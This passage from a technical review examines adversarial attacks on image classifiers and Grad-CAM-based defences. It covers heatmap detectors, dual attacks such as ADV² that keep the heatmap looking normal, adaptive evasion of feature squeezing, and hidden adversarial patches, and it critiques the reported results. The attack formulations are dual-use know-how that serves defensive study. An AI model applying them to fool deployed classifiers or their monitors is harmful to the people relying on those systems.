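Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, measured the effect over a whole test set. They trained five networks to recognise 50 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, and attacked them with FGSM at four strengths. They computed the perturbations on ResNet50 and used the same altered images against all five networks.

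For each image, they compared the Grad-CAM maps before and after the attack and turned the structural similarity (SSIM) into a measure of difference:

$$\mathrm{NISSIM}=\frac{1-\mathrm{SSIM}}{2}$$

The average over the test set is the "mean observed dissimilarity", or MOD. The "variation in dissimilarity" is the standard deviation of NISSIM across attack strengths. It is small if a network's maps change by similar amounts under weak and strong attacks. The table converts MOD back into average SSIM, so lower numbers mean larger changes to the map. The accuracies are for photographs without preprocessing.

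| Network | SSIM, ε = 0.01 | SSIM, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| ResNet50 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 70.6% |
| ResNet101 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% |
| InceptionNet v3 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 25.3% |
| XceptionNet | 0.68 | 0.44 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 56.4% |

The maps of all five networks changed more as the attack grew stronger, except for a tiny reversal in InceptionNet v3 between the two strongest attacks. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that networks fail under attack because the regions they rely on shift, but their numbers don't support this very well. At ε = 0.01, the maps had already changed noticeably, yet accuracy was almost the same or slightly higher. At ε = 0.1, the maps of ResNet50 and InceptionNet v3 had changed by nearly the same amount,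 but one network was still right about 71% of the time and the other only 25%.

The experiment also lacks a control with random noise of the same size, so we cannot tell how much of the change is specific to attacks. JPEG compression alone lowered the SSIM of Grad-CAM maps to between 0.43 and 0.71 in the skin and chest images of Repetto and colleagues.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found no consistent direction to the changes in the heatmaps. Sometimes the highlighted region grew, sometimes it shrank, and sometimes the background lit up. They could not predict which would happen for a given image, so a detector can't look for just one pattern.

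### Painting the heatmap onto the image

Heatmap detectors are based on the assumptions that the map should fall on the object when the network's answer is correct and somewhere else when it is wrong. The 2021 review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* gives reasons for caution about both assumptions. In its examples, networks did not necessarily use the salient regions of clean images to predict the right class, and different attacks produced different Grad-CAM maps.

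A detector also needs a way to identify a misplaced map without the object's location or the clean original for comparison. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, use the classifier itself for this. Their detector computes the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, overlays it on the image with a strength θ, and classifies the result again. If the map lies on the object, the overlay should not change the predicted class. If the class does change, the detector rejects the image. The detector uses no other feature, so there is no separate classifier to train.

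They tested the detector on ImageNet photographs with VGG16 and ResNet50. They attacked the images with FGSM and with Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), which uses optimisation to find a very small perturbation that produces the wrong class. To disrupt the perturbation, they also tried swapping the image's red and blue channels and subtracting the average brightness. The table gives false alarms as the share of clean images whose label changed.

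| Network and image change | θ | False alarms | FGSM caught | C&W caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, none | 0.1 | 5.2% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| VGG16, none | 0.5 | 30.5% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| VGG16, brightness | 0 | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.1 | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| ResNet50, none | 0.1 | 14.8% | 22.2% | 27.2% |
| ResNet50, none | 0.5 | 76.3% | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| ResNet50, brightness | 0 | 7.4% | 88.2% | 68.5% |
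| ResNet50, brightness | 0.1 | 6.4% | 89.2% | 72.8% |

The heatmap alone is a poor detector. On ResNet50 with θ at 0.5, it flagged 77.2% of the C&W images and 76.3% of the clean ones, so being flagged was almost no evidence that an image had been attacked.

Most of the detection is possible without a heatmap, as the rows with θ = 0 show. On VGG16, subtracting the brightness caught 82.8% of FGSM images without the heatmap and the same share with it at θ = 0.1. Against C&W, the heatmap added about six percentage points on VGG16 and four on ResNet50. With swapped colours, adding the heatmap at θ = 0.1 made detection slightly worse on VGG16, where the share of C&W images caught fell from 53.6% to 47.8%.

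Ye and colleagues acknowledge that swapping colours is not robust by itself, because an attacker who knows about it can build the perturbation in a different colour space. This is partly why they add the heatmap. But an attacker who also knows about the heatmap can try to build a perturbation that keeps the wrong label after the overlay. Ye and colleagues did not test this kind of adaptive attack. Their clean set contained only unaltered ImageNet photographs, so the false-alarm rates don't cover noisy, compressed or partly hidden images.

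A later retest suggests that an attacker may not need to know about the detector to evade it. Sim and Song (2025), in *A Generalized Framework for Adversarial Attack Detection and Prevention*, ran the brightness version with θ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, using three classifiers. It caught 74% to 81% of DeepFool and C&W images but only 6% to 9% of PGD images. Their precision and recall figures imply that it also flagged about 24% to 33% of clean images, so a PGD image was less likely to be flagged than a clean one.

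This makes sense if PGD pushes images deep into the wrong class. DeepFool and C&W stop soon after the label changes, so a small disturbance can change it back. PGD keeps altering the image, and the wrong label may become more stable than the correct label of a clean image. The retest isn't entirely fair, since Ye and colleagues had found CIFAR-10's 32×32-pixel images hard for their method and left those results out.

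### Comparing two heatmaps

Sim and Song's own detector creates a substitute for the missing clean image. It works in four steps:

1. The classifier labels the input. Call the result label A.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, reconstructs the input. A second classifier labels the reconstruction, which gives label B.
3. Grad-CAM makes one map for label A and one for label B, and the detector takes the ten brightest pixels from each.
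4. The detector measures how well the two groups of pixels separate, and raises an alarm if the score is above zero.

The score is the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of clustering. For each pixel $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other pixels in its own group and $b(i)$ its average distance to the pixels in the other group. Then

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),\,b(i))}$$

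and the detector needs one value for all 20 pixels, normally their average. If pixels within each group are about 2 apart and the groups are 32 apart, the score is about 0.94. If the two groups are identical, each pixel has the same total distance to both, but $a(i)$ divides it by 9 and $b(i)$ divides it by 10, so the score is exactly −0.1.

The coefficient is very sensitive to small shifts. Sim and Song enlarged the images to 224×224 pixels, so ResNet18's final map has 7×7 cells, each covering 32×32 pixels. After interpolation, the ten brightest pixels will usually cluster around one peak. If that peak moves by one cell, the score is already close to its maximum of 1, and moving the peak to the opposite corner of the image can hardly raise the score further.

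Sim and Song used ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and VGG16, each fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They trained the autoencoder and the second classifier together on 50,000 clean images and 50,000 attacked ones, using FGSM for one version and PGD for another. They tested on all 10,000 clean test images and the attacked images that had fooled the classifier. Sim and Song don't state false-alarm rates, so those in the table are calculated from precision, recall and the number of successful attacks.

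| Classifier | Trained on | False alarms | FGSM caught | PGD caught | DeepFool caught | C&W caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | FGSM | 6.7% | 91.9% | 95.6% | 89.7% | 91.3% |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 5.5% | 86.3% | 93.8% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | FGSM | 10.6% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | PGD | 8.1% | 93.4% | 95.8% | 86.2% | 91.5% |
| VGG16 | FGSM | 6.8% | 91.3% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 93.7% |
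| VGG16 | PGD | 7.9% | 88.4% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% |

Results were similar for a fifth attack, BIM, which is PGD without the random starting point. These rates are far better than those in the retest of the overlay detector, but they would still cause problems where attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 were a PGD attack, the first ResNet18 version would raise about 70 false alarms for every attack it caught.

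Sim and Song did not test a detector that compares only the two labels, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps contribute. A disagreement between labels A and B is already strong evidence of an attack, because the second classifier has learned to recover the right label from attacked images. Their description is also somewhat unclear about whether the second map comes from the input or the reconstruction. If both maps come from the same image and the same network, equal labels always give identical maps, a score of −0.1 and no alarm. The heatmaps could then only cancel alarms that comparing the labels would have raised.

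Their failure cases also suggest that detection depends on the labels. False alarms mostly involved similar classes, such as cats and dogs or trucks and cars, which the two classifiers could easily label differently. In the missed attacks, the reconstruction had not restored the original label, and the two maps looked the same.

An adaptive attacker would try to cause this failure by searching for a perturbation that gives the same wrong label before and after reconstruction. Every step from pixels to label B is a neural network, so a white-box attacker can compute the gradients for this search. Sim and Song did not test such an attack. They did test AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks, and caught at least 93% of its images, which they present as evidence for real-world use. But they aimed AutoAttack at the classifier, not the detector. They also let it change each pixel by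 up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large are easy to see, and the limit is nearly ten times the 8/255 used for FGSM and PGD.

The clean set again contained only unaltered test images. This matters especially here because the autoencoder reconstructs even clean images roughly, with an average SSIM of 0.53 to the originals. It might handle blurred or compressed images worse, and the second classifier might then give them a different label.

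### Telling an attack from random noise

Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *NoiseCAM*, compared adversarial perturbations with ordinary noise. They used DLFuzz, which looks for perturbations that cause a wrong class while activating as many of the network's units as possible, and found at least one adversarial example for 48% of their ImageNet photographs. For each perturbation, they generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They then compared VGG-16's Grad-CAM maps for the clean, attacked and noisy versions, layer by layer.

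Noise also shifted the heatmaps, although it rarely changed the predicted class. Attacks shifted them more on average, but stronger attacks did not consistently cause larger shifts. Perturbations scaled to a quarter of their original strength changed the heatmaps more than those scaled to two or four times that strength.

Their first detector tries to estimate how much movement noise alone would cause:

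1. Compress the input with principal component analysis, keeping 99% of its information, and treat the result as the clean image.
2. Treat whatever the compression removed as noise, and measure its mean and standard deviation.
3. Add random noise with these properties to the clean image at least 50 times, and record how far the Grad-CAM map moves each time.
4. Raise an alarm if the map of the actual input has moved clearly further.

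This design sensibly gives each image its own baseline instead of using one threshold for all, but it proved unreliable. Tan and colleagues used the layer where attacks disturbed the maps most, the first convolution of VGG-16's fifth block, but that layer was also sensitive to random noise.

Their second detector, NoiseCAM, worked better. It computes two sets of weights for the feature maps of an early layer, the third convolution. The first set follows Grad-CAM++ and has one weight per map. The second follows LayerCAM, a variant that weights each cell by its own positive gradient. NoiseCAM subtracts the second set from the first and uses the difference to draw a map. In the example images, attacks left speckles on this map, while Gaussian noise and clean photographs left it blank. A clustering algorithm counts the groups of speckles, and the detector raises an alarm if there are more than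 three.

Tan and colleagues plot the detection rates without listing them, so NoiseCAM is hard to compare with the other detectors. NoiseCAM also no longer tests whether the network relied on the wrong part of the image. VGG-16's third convolution still has a resolution of 112×112 cells for a 224×224 image, so a heatmap from that layer can show the texture of the perturbation itself. Gaussian noise is a useful control, but it lacks the structure of JPEG blocks, film grain or foliage, any of which might leave speckles of its own. Tan and colleagues tested none of these, nor any adaptive attack, which could add a term to the optimisation to keep the speckles below the alarm level.

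None of these four detectors has therefore been tested against an attacker trying to evade it. Such an attacker could also keep the heatmap looking normal while changing the predicted class, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did.

### Retraining on masked images

Heatmaps can also serve as a guide for training, so that the network itself becomes harder to fool. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, used Grad-CAM to remove unimportant or unstable regions from the training images and then retrained a small convolutional network on what was left. They tried three kinds of mask:

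- A binary mask keeps the pixels where the normalised heatmap of a ResNet-50 exceeds 80% of its own mean, and blacks out the rest.
- A blurred mask keeps the important regions sharp and replaces the others with a blurred copy.
- A difference mask dims regions that the small network's heatmap highlights but the stronger ResNet-50's does not.

The blurred mask gave the largest reported gain against PGD. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 0.1 from 0% to 9.89%, but a network that gave every image the same label would score 10%, because the dataset has ten classes. The other results are also close to chance. On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, accuracy under PGD rose from about 0% to between 0.74% and 1.20%.

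Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also stayed between 9.3% and 10.5% as ε rose from 0.01 to 0.1. A network with some resistance should do better against a weak attack than against one ten times as strong. The nearly constant accuracy suggests that the retrained network's answers under attack depended little on the images.

The difference mask had smaller effects. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Against PGD, Wang, Uddin and colleagues describe an improvement for weak attacks, but at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 the mask lowered accuracy from 8.91% to 8.26%. At every higher attack strength, accuracy was 0% with or without the mask.

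Adaptive attacks are simpler to assess for this defence because it is the retrained network itself, with no separate detector to evade, so running PGD on that network attacks the defence directly. The data also included ordinary variation, as the third dataset, CIFAR-10-C, contains images with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and changes in brightness. On these images, the blurred mask lowered accuracy under the weakest PGD attack from 12.66% to 8.83%, which is below chance.

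## Attacks that change the class and keep a normal-looking heatmap

If a detector inspects heatmaps, an attacker has a reason to control them. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, by Zhang and colleagues, presents a dual attack for this situation, ADV², which forces a chosen wrong class while keeping the heatmap close to the original.

### How ADV² works

ADV² minimises the two-part loss given earlier for dual attacks. The class loss is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability, and the map loss is the sum of squared differences between the current map and the desired one. Each step is a PGD step on the combined loss:

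$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\big[-\log P_{c_t}(x^t)+\lambda\,\lVert g(x^t)-m_t\rVert_2^2\big]\Big)$$

Here $c_t$ is the wrong class, $g$ is the explanation method and $m_t$ is the original heatmap. The step size $\alpha$ is 1/255, and $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within 0.031 (about 8/255) of its original value. For attacks on CAM, $\lambda$ is 0.204.

The sign function moves each pixel in whichever direction lowers the total. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the class loss at a rate of 3 but raises the map loss at a rate of 10. With $\lambda=0.204$, the total changes at a rate of $-3+2.04=-0.96$, so the attack brightens the pixel. With $\lambda=0.5$, the rate is $+2$, so the attack darkens it. Zhang and colleagues found it faster to run several hundred steps of the ordinary attack first and then add the map loss.

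CAM is easy to attack in this way. The map is a fixed weighted sum of the network's activations, so an attacker can backpropagate the map loss to the pixels through the same layers as the class loss.

The two-map example shows that the two goals can be compatible. As in the discussion of the airliner test, add a third feature map that has a weight of 40 for "airliner" and no effect on other classes. Raising one cell of it to 4.8 changes the prediction, but it also puts the entire airliner heatmap in that cell. The attacker can instead divide the 4.8 between two cells:

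$$A^3=\begin{bmatrix}3.6&0\\0&1.2\end{bmatrix},\qquad L^{\mathrm{airliner}}=10\,A^3=\begin{bmatrix}36&0\\0&12\end{bmatrix}$$

The mean of the map is still 1.2, so the airliner logit is 48, compared with 2 for "dog". After normalisation, the airliner heatmap has 75% of its intensity in the top-left cell and 25% in the bottom-right, the same as the original heatmap for "dog". The dog heatmap hasn't changed either, so computing both maps wouldn't reveal the attack.

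Zhang and colleagues also attacked three other explanation methods, each of which needed an adjustment:

- Plain gradient maps have no useful gradient in a ReLU network, so the attack uses a smooth approximation to the slope of ReLU.
- MASK searches for the smallest part of an image whose replacement with noise lowers the class score. Because each map is the result of its own search, the attack alternates between updating the map and updating the image.
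- RTS trains a second network to predict the map directly. The attack adds a loss term for that network's internal representation of the image.

### Results on photographs and skin lesions

Zhang and colleagues tested two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each classifier, they drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly and gave each photograph a random wrong class as its target. The table compares ADV² with ordinary PGD. The distances are average absolute differences per pixel between the heatmaps before and after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, the maps $P$ and $Q$ from the comparison of measures would be 0.33 apart after dividing each by its peak.

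| Explanation method | ADV² success, ResNet / DenseNet | Map distance on ResNet, PGD → ADV² | Map distance on DenseNet, PGD → ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 100% / 100% | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.31 → 0.04 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.27 → 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.26 → 0.02 |

PGD also reached its target class every time, so preserving the map had almost no effect on the attacker's success rate. Zhang and colleagues report that the distances were more than 60% below those for PGD with every method. For CAM the reduction was 77% on ResNet and 87% on DenseNet, but for plain gradients on DenseNet the rounded figures give only about 55%.

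They also attacked Grad-CAM directly. The attack succeeded on every image, with a map distance of 0.07, compared with 0.22 for PGD. The PGD figure is the same as for CAM on ResNet, which is expected if they used that network, because CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map there up to scale.

The average intersection over union (IoU) with the original map was above 0.5 for all four methods. Zhang and colleagues treat 0.5 as the threshold for a plausible map, following a convention in object detection. This is lenient, since two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.5 share only two thirds of their area. The comparison with PGD is more convincing. On ResNet, the IoU was 0.21 with PGD and 0.65 with ADV² for MASK, and 0.29 with PGD and 0.93 with ADV² for RTS.

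A familiar heatmap may not help the attacker much with ordinary photographs, because anyone can see that a dog is not an airliner. It matters more when the reviewer can't easily check the label. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a classifier that had come second in a 2018 competition to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven disease categories. The IoU exceeded 0.62 for all four methods, and the CAM distance was 0.06 with ADV², compared with 0.25 with PGD. They judged the similarity of the maps by eye and by these measures, and did not test whether dermatologists would accept them.

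### Evading a second detector

A defender might combine heatmap inspection with a detector that ignores heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues tried feature squeezing, which simplifies the image and checks whether the prediction changes. Some versions reduce the number of colours, and others smooth the image, either locally or by averaging similar regions across it. The table gives the share of attacked images that each version caught on ResNet.

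| Simplification | PGD | ADV² on MASK | Adaptive ADV² on MASK | ADV² on RTS | Adaptive ADV² on RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit colour | 92.3% | 84.1% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 29.4% |
| 3-bit colour | 72.7% | 89.2% | 35.9% | 88.3% | 13.9% |
| Local smoothing | 97.3% | 98.6% | 16.5% | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52.3% | 74.7% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 29.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ADV² and PGD are about equally detectable, but ADV² was clearly easier to detect in two of the four comparisons. Preserving the heatmap may make the wrong label less stable.

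The adaptive versions remove most of this weakness. Against smoothing, the attacker adds a loss term that penalises differences between the predictions for the image and its smoothed copy. Against colour reduction, the attacker first finds an adversarial image with few colours, then looks for a full-colour image with similar class probabilities. Detection rates fell sharply in most cases, while the heatmaps' IoU barely changed, going from 0.65 to 0.61 for MASK and from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS. Detectors such as Sim and Song's may also be vulnerable, because they too compare the labels of an image and a processed copy.

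### The gap between prediction and explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute these attacks to what they call the prediction-interpretation gap. If an explanation method captures only part of what determines the prediction, an attacker can manipulate the prediction and the explanation separately.

To test this, they tried to produce heatmaps unrelated to the image. For each photograph they picked a random wrong class and a target map, a rectangle or circle of random size and position with ones inside and zeros outside. The attack reached the wrong class for 99% of images with MASK and 100% with the other methods. The CAM maps ended up 0.04 from their targets and 0.50 from the original maps, so the attacker controlled them almost completely. Plain gradient maps were much harder to control, ending up 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the original.

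In a second version, the target map came from a photograph of yet another class. The network might then predict one class for an image while its heatmap matched that of an unrelated picture. All the attacks reached their target classes, with an average confidence of at least 0.99.

The CAM result shows that changing each pixel by at most about 8/255 can produce a heatmap of the attacker's choice, at least when the attacker is also changing the class. The earlier argument about rearranging cells did not settle whether such small changes could do this.

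It is less clear that CAM is at fault. Draelos and Carin's proof still holds under attack, so if the map shows a circle in the sky, the activations in those cells are what raised the score. The problem may instead be that each cell's activations depend on an area of the image much larger than the cell. Zhang and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they describe as speculation, that each method captures one aspect of the network. For example, CAM shows internal activations, while MASK shows how the output responds to changes in the input.

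### Which class the heatmap explains

Boopathy and colleagues argue that hiding an attack is harder than these results suggest. They say earlier experiments made it look easy by comparing heatmaps for only one class, whereas an attack changes the maps for both the original class $y$ and the new class $y'$.

Their argument is short. Let $M_c(x)$ be the CAM for class $c$, scaled so that its cells add up to the logit $S_c(x)$. If the total of a map changes by some amount, the absolute changes in its cells must add up to at least that amount:

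$$\lVert M_y(x)-M_y(x')\rVert_1\ge S_y(x)-S_y(x')$$

$$\lVert M_{y'}(x)-M_{y'}(x')\rVert_1\ge S_{y'}(x')-S_{y'}(x)$$

The network now predicts $y'$, so $S_{y'}(x')$ is at least as large as $S_y(x')$. Adding the two lines therefore gives a combined change of at least $S_y(x)-S_{y'}(x)$ for any such perturbation. This is the margin by which the correct class originally led $y'$. In the dog example, the margin was 2 and the maps changed by 48 in total, all of it in the airliner map.

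Boopathy and colleagues then tried to minimise the combined change in the heatmaps for the correct and wrong classes while still making the model predict the wrong class. The combined change stayed high even when they allowed larger perturbations. In one example, an attack that preserved only the heatmap for the correct class changed the heatmap for the wrong class more than PGD did.

But the comparison requires the clean image, and a defender who has that can classify it instead. It also requires unnormalised maps. The airliner map in the example went from blank to a perfect copy of the dog map, and a reviewer who sees only the normalised result cannot tell that it used to be blank. The bound is more useful in training, where the clean image is available.

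Zhang and colleagues derive a similar limit for integrated gradients. The total change in the map must be at least as large as the change in the predicted probability, but they note that this limit may be loose enough for an attack to succeed.

The choice of class also matters in an experiment by Subramanya and colleagues. They perturbed 5,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 8/255 per pixel to make VGG19 predict a random wrong class, then compared the Grad-CAM maps for the *original* class before and after. They measured similarity by histogram intersection, which is 1 for identical maps. If this means summing the smaller of the two normalised values in each cell, $P$ and $Q$ score 0.5.

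| Image | Histogram intersection with original map | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| After PGD | 0.77 | 67.7% |
| After attack on class and map | 0.64 | 76.0% |

Subramanya and colleagues wanted to disturb the map, and they count a lower intersection and a higher localisation error as success. In the last row, the attack that took account of the map changed it more than PGD did, which would be a failure if the aim were to preserve the map. In their examples, the new map highlights the object less. The experiment therefore doesn't test how hard it is to keep a map looking normal.

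One loss term in their attack would have no effect as described. The term suppresses the heatmap inside a patch, and they extend the patch to the whole image. But they also normalise the map to sum to one, so the term would always equal one. Presumably they used a map without this normalisation when they ran the attack.

The PGD row also shows that, after an ordinary attack, boxes drawn from the map for the original class, which the network no longer predicts, were almost as accurate as before. Selvaraju and colleagues had seen the same thing in their single photograph of a dog and a cat, and here it holds on average over thousands of images.

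### Attacking without the model's gradients

ADV² needs full access to the classifier. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can only submit images and see the classifier's output. It adapts AdvEdge, a variant of ADV² that concentrates the perturbation on image edges within the highlighted region.

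The attacker first uses AdvEdge to make adversarial images for a substitute classifier whose weights are available. These images become the starting population of a genetic algorithm. In each round, the algorithm picks two images at random, scores them by querying the target classifier, mixes parts of the better one into the worse one, and adds random changes. It stops when an image meets the attack's requirements or the queries run out.

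The attack was tested on one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255. It fooled DenseNet-169 on 99% of the photographs, using 210 queries on average, and ResNet-50 on all of them, using 189 on average. Any wrong class counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than a specific wrong class.

The evidence on heatmaps is more limited. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested only CAM and found the maps before and after the attack hard to tell apart by eye or by IoU. But they did not compare these maps with those from an ordinary black-box attack. Their attacker also has no access to the target's heatmaps, so any similarity must largely carry over from the substitute classifier.

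### One perturbation for many images

Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, looked for a single perturbation that works on most images. They trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into a perturbation of fixed strength, with the loss

$$\max\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}},\,\delta\}+\lambda\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert_2$$

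The class loss falls as the perturbation fools the classifier more thoroughly. Once the loss drops below the constant $\delta$, the first term stops changing, and the generator is trained only to keep the heatmaps the same.

The table shows results for DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. UAP and GUAP are existing universal perturbations designed without regard to heatmaps. The new perturbations come from the better of two generators, trained separately for CAM and for Grad-CAM.

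| Perturbation | Predictions changed | CAM IoU | Grad-CAM IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | 78.4% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| GUAP | 77.0% | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| New, trained for CAM | 76.6% | 0.63 | – |
| New, trained for Grad-CAM | 77.5% | – | 0.51 |

The heatmaps are only slightly better preserved than with GUAP. Ning and colleagues describe the resulting maps as indistinguishable from the originals, which is hard to reconcile with an IoU of 0.51.

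These scores also need to be read with caution, because the same UAP images scored 0.52 with CAM and 0.36 with Grad-CAM, although the two maps should match on this network apart from scaling and the ReLU. The difference probably comes from how the researchers normalised the maps, chose the layer or set the threshold. Ning and colleagues also made perturbations for individual images, which reached a Grad-CAM IoU of 0.65 on ResNet18, compared with 0.55 for PGD. Ordinary PGD already exceeded the 0.5 threshold that Zhang and colleagues use for a plausible map.

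A universal perturbation that makes classifiers mislabel every image would soon be noticed. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) describes a perturbation meant to affect only one class, for example by making classifiers label dogs as geese. Averaged over four classifiers and three explanation methods, the attack succeeded on 74% of images from the chosen class, and the CAM maps had an IoU above 0.6 with the originals. However, the same perturbation also made the classifiers mislabel about a third of images from other classes, compared with 41.5% for an earlier attack. Anyone monitoring the classifier's accuracy would probably still notice.

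### A-SAGE and vision transformers

A heatmap that has moved can also mislead a reviewer if it seems to justify the wrong answer. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, AAAI 2026) presents A-SAGE, an attack meant to forge such heatmaps for vision transformers. The heatmaps come from AttnLRP, the transformer version of LRP, not from Grad-CAM.

A-SAGE adds two terms to a loss that pushes the network away from the correct class. One term rewards high entropy in the attention weights, which determine how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. High entropy means that the weights are spread out. The entropy is 0 bits when a patch draws on only one other patch, and about 7.6 bits when it draws equally on 196 patches.

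The other term acts on the heatmap $R$. The attacker marks the patches with the highest scores in the original heatmap as "key" and the rest as "background", then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{map}}=\operatorname{mean}_{\mathrm{key}}R-\operatorname{mean}_{\mathrm{background}}R$$

This lowers the scores of the patches that mattered and raises the others.

Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, that all the networks had classified correctly. They allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, twice the limit for ADV², and ran the attack for 12 steps. The attack almost always succeeded on the transformers that the attacker could access. The table shows how often the same images fooled networks that the attacker had not used.

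| Images made on | ViT-B | DeiT-B | TNT-S | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S | 79.4% | 91.2% | 81.5% | 49.7% | 41.2% |
| ViT-B | – | 46.0% | 40.6% | 21.6% | 17.1% |

CaiT-S, ViT-B, DeiT-B and TNT-S are transformers, and the two ResNets are convolutional. The attack transferred far better from CaiT-S than from ViT-B. With ViT-B as the source, an earlier attack that ignores explanations did better on DeiT-B (56.8%) and ResNet-50 (37.1%).

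The explanation terms account for only part of the attack's success. With a third transformer as the source, the attack using the class loss alone changed an average of 76.0% of the other transformers' predictions and 30.6% of the convolutional networks'. Adding both explanation terms raised these figures to 83.0% and 39.9%.

The evidence for forged explanations is weaker than the evidence for wrong classes. The cosine similarity between heatmaps before and after the attack clustered around 0, so the attack replaces the original map, and a detector that compared the two maps would detect the change. Zheng and colleagues use example pictures to support the claim that the new map looks convincing. In one, the network labels an espresso "eggnog" and the heatmap highlights the pale froth.

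Nothing in the loss requires this. According to the paper's algorithm, the map term acts on the heatmap for the correct class and raises the whole background without picking out features of the wrong class. The froth may be what made the network predict "eggnog". If so, the heatmap accurately explains a mistake, and it would still reassure a reviewer who didn't know what was in the cup. The pictures are also the only evidence that the forged maps transfer to other networks.

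### How much a normal heatmap is worth as evidence

The value of a normal-looking heatmap depends on what kind of attack the defender expects. If one image in 100 is an attack, and a detector flags 90% of ordinary attacks and 5% of clean images, then an image that passes has about a 1 in 940 chance of being an attack. If the attacker instead uses a dual attack whose heatmaps are flagged at the same 5% rate as clean images, the chance stays at 1 in 100, so passing is no evidence that the image is clean.

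In the results for CAM and Grad-CAM, a white-box attacker comes close to the second case. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* similarly calls the stability of an explanation a misleading proxy for the robustness of a decision. A normal-looking heatmap therefore doesn't show that an input is free of attack. Checking the heatmap still has some value against attackers who don't expect the check, and perhaps against those who can't get a good substitute for the classifier. Using a different explanation method for the check may also help, because images made to fool one method often fail to fool another.

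## An adversarial patch that Grad-CAM does not highlight

Dual attacks such as ADV² change pixels all over the image, so it is hard to tell whether the heatmap is wrong or the evidence for the prediction has moved. Subramanya and colleagues avoided this problem by confining the attack to a small square in one corner.

### A test with a known cause

In the main example, a network labels a photograph "French bulldog". Adding a patch in the top-left corner, away from the dog, changes the label to "soccer ball". No other pixel changes, so the patch must have caused the new label, and a heatmap for "soccer ball" that leaves the patch blank fails to show the cause. Checking the heatmap therefore doesn't require judging what a sensible map would look like, as it would after an attack on the whole image.

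Grad-CAM passes this test with ordinary patches, which it highlights strongly. To make it fail, Subramanya and colleagues added a penalty to the usual patch attack:

$$\min_z\;\Big[-\log P_t(\tilde x)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}\,\hat G^{\,t}_{ij}(\tilde x)\Big],\qquad \tilde x=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot z$$

Here $z$ holds the patch's pixels, $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the network gives the target class $t$ a high probability. $\hat G^{\,t}$ is the Grad-CAM map for that class, scaled to sum to one, so the second term is $\lambda$ times the energy ratio. The attack therefore directly optimizes the ratio later used to measure its success.

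For the main experiment, the algorithm started from random pixels and took 750 steps. Each step moved every patch pixel by 0.005 in the direction that lowered the loss, then clipped it to the valid range. The algorithm made a separate patch for each photograph, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. Unlike the airliner test, this experiment always used the map for the target class.

### How well the patch hides

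The table compares ordinary patches with hidden ones, all covering 8.2% of the image.

| Network and goal | Ordinary patch: success | Ordinary patch: energy ratio | Hidden patch: success | Hidden patch: energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, chosen class | 99.98% | 76.26% | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| VGG19, any wrong class | 99.94% | 50.87% | 99.95% | 2.61% |
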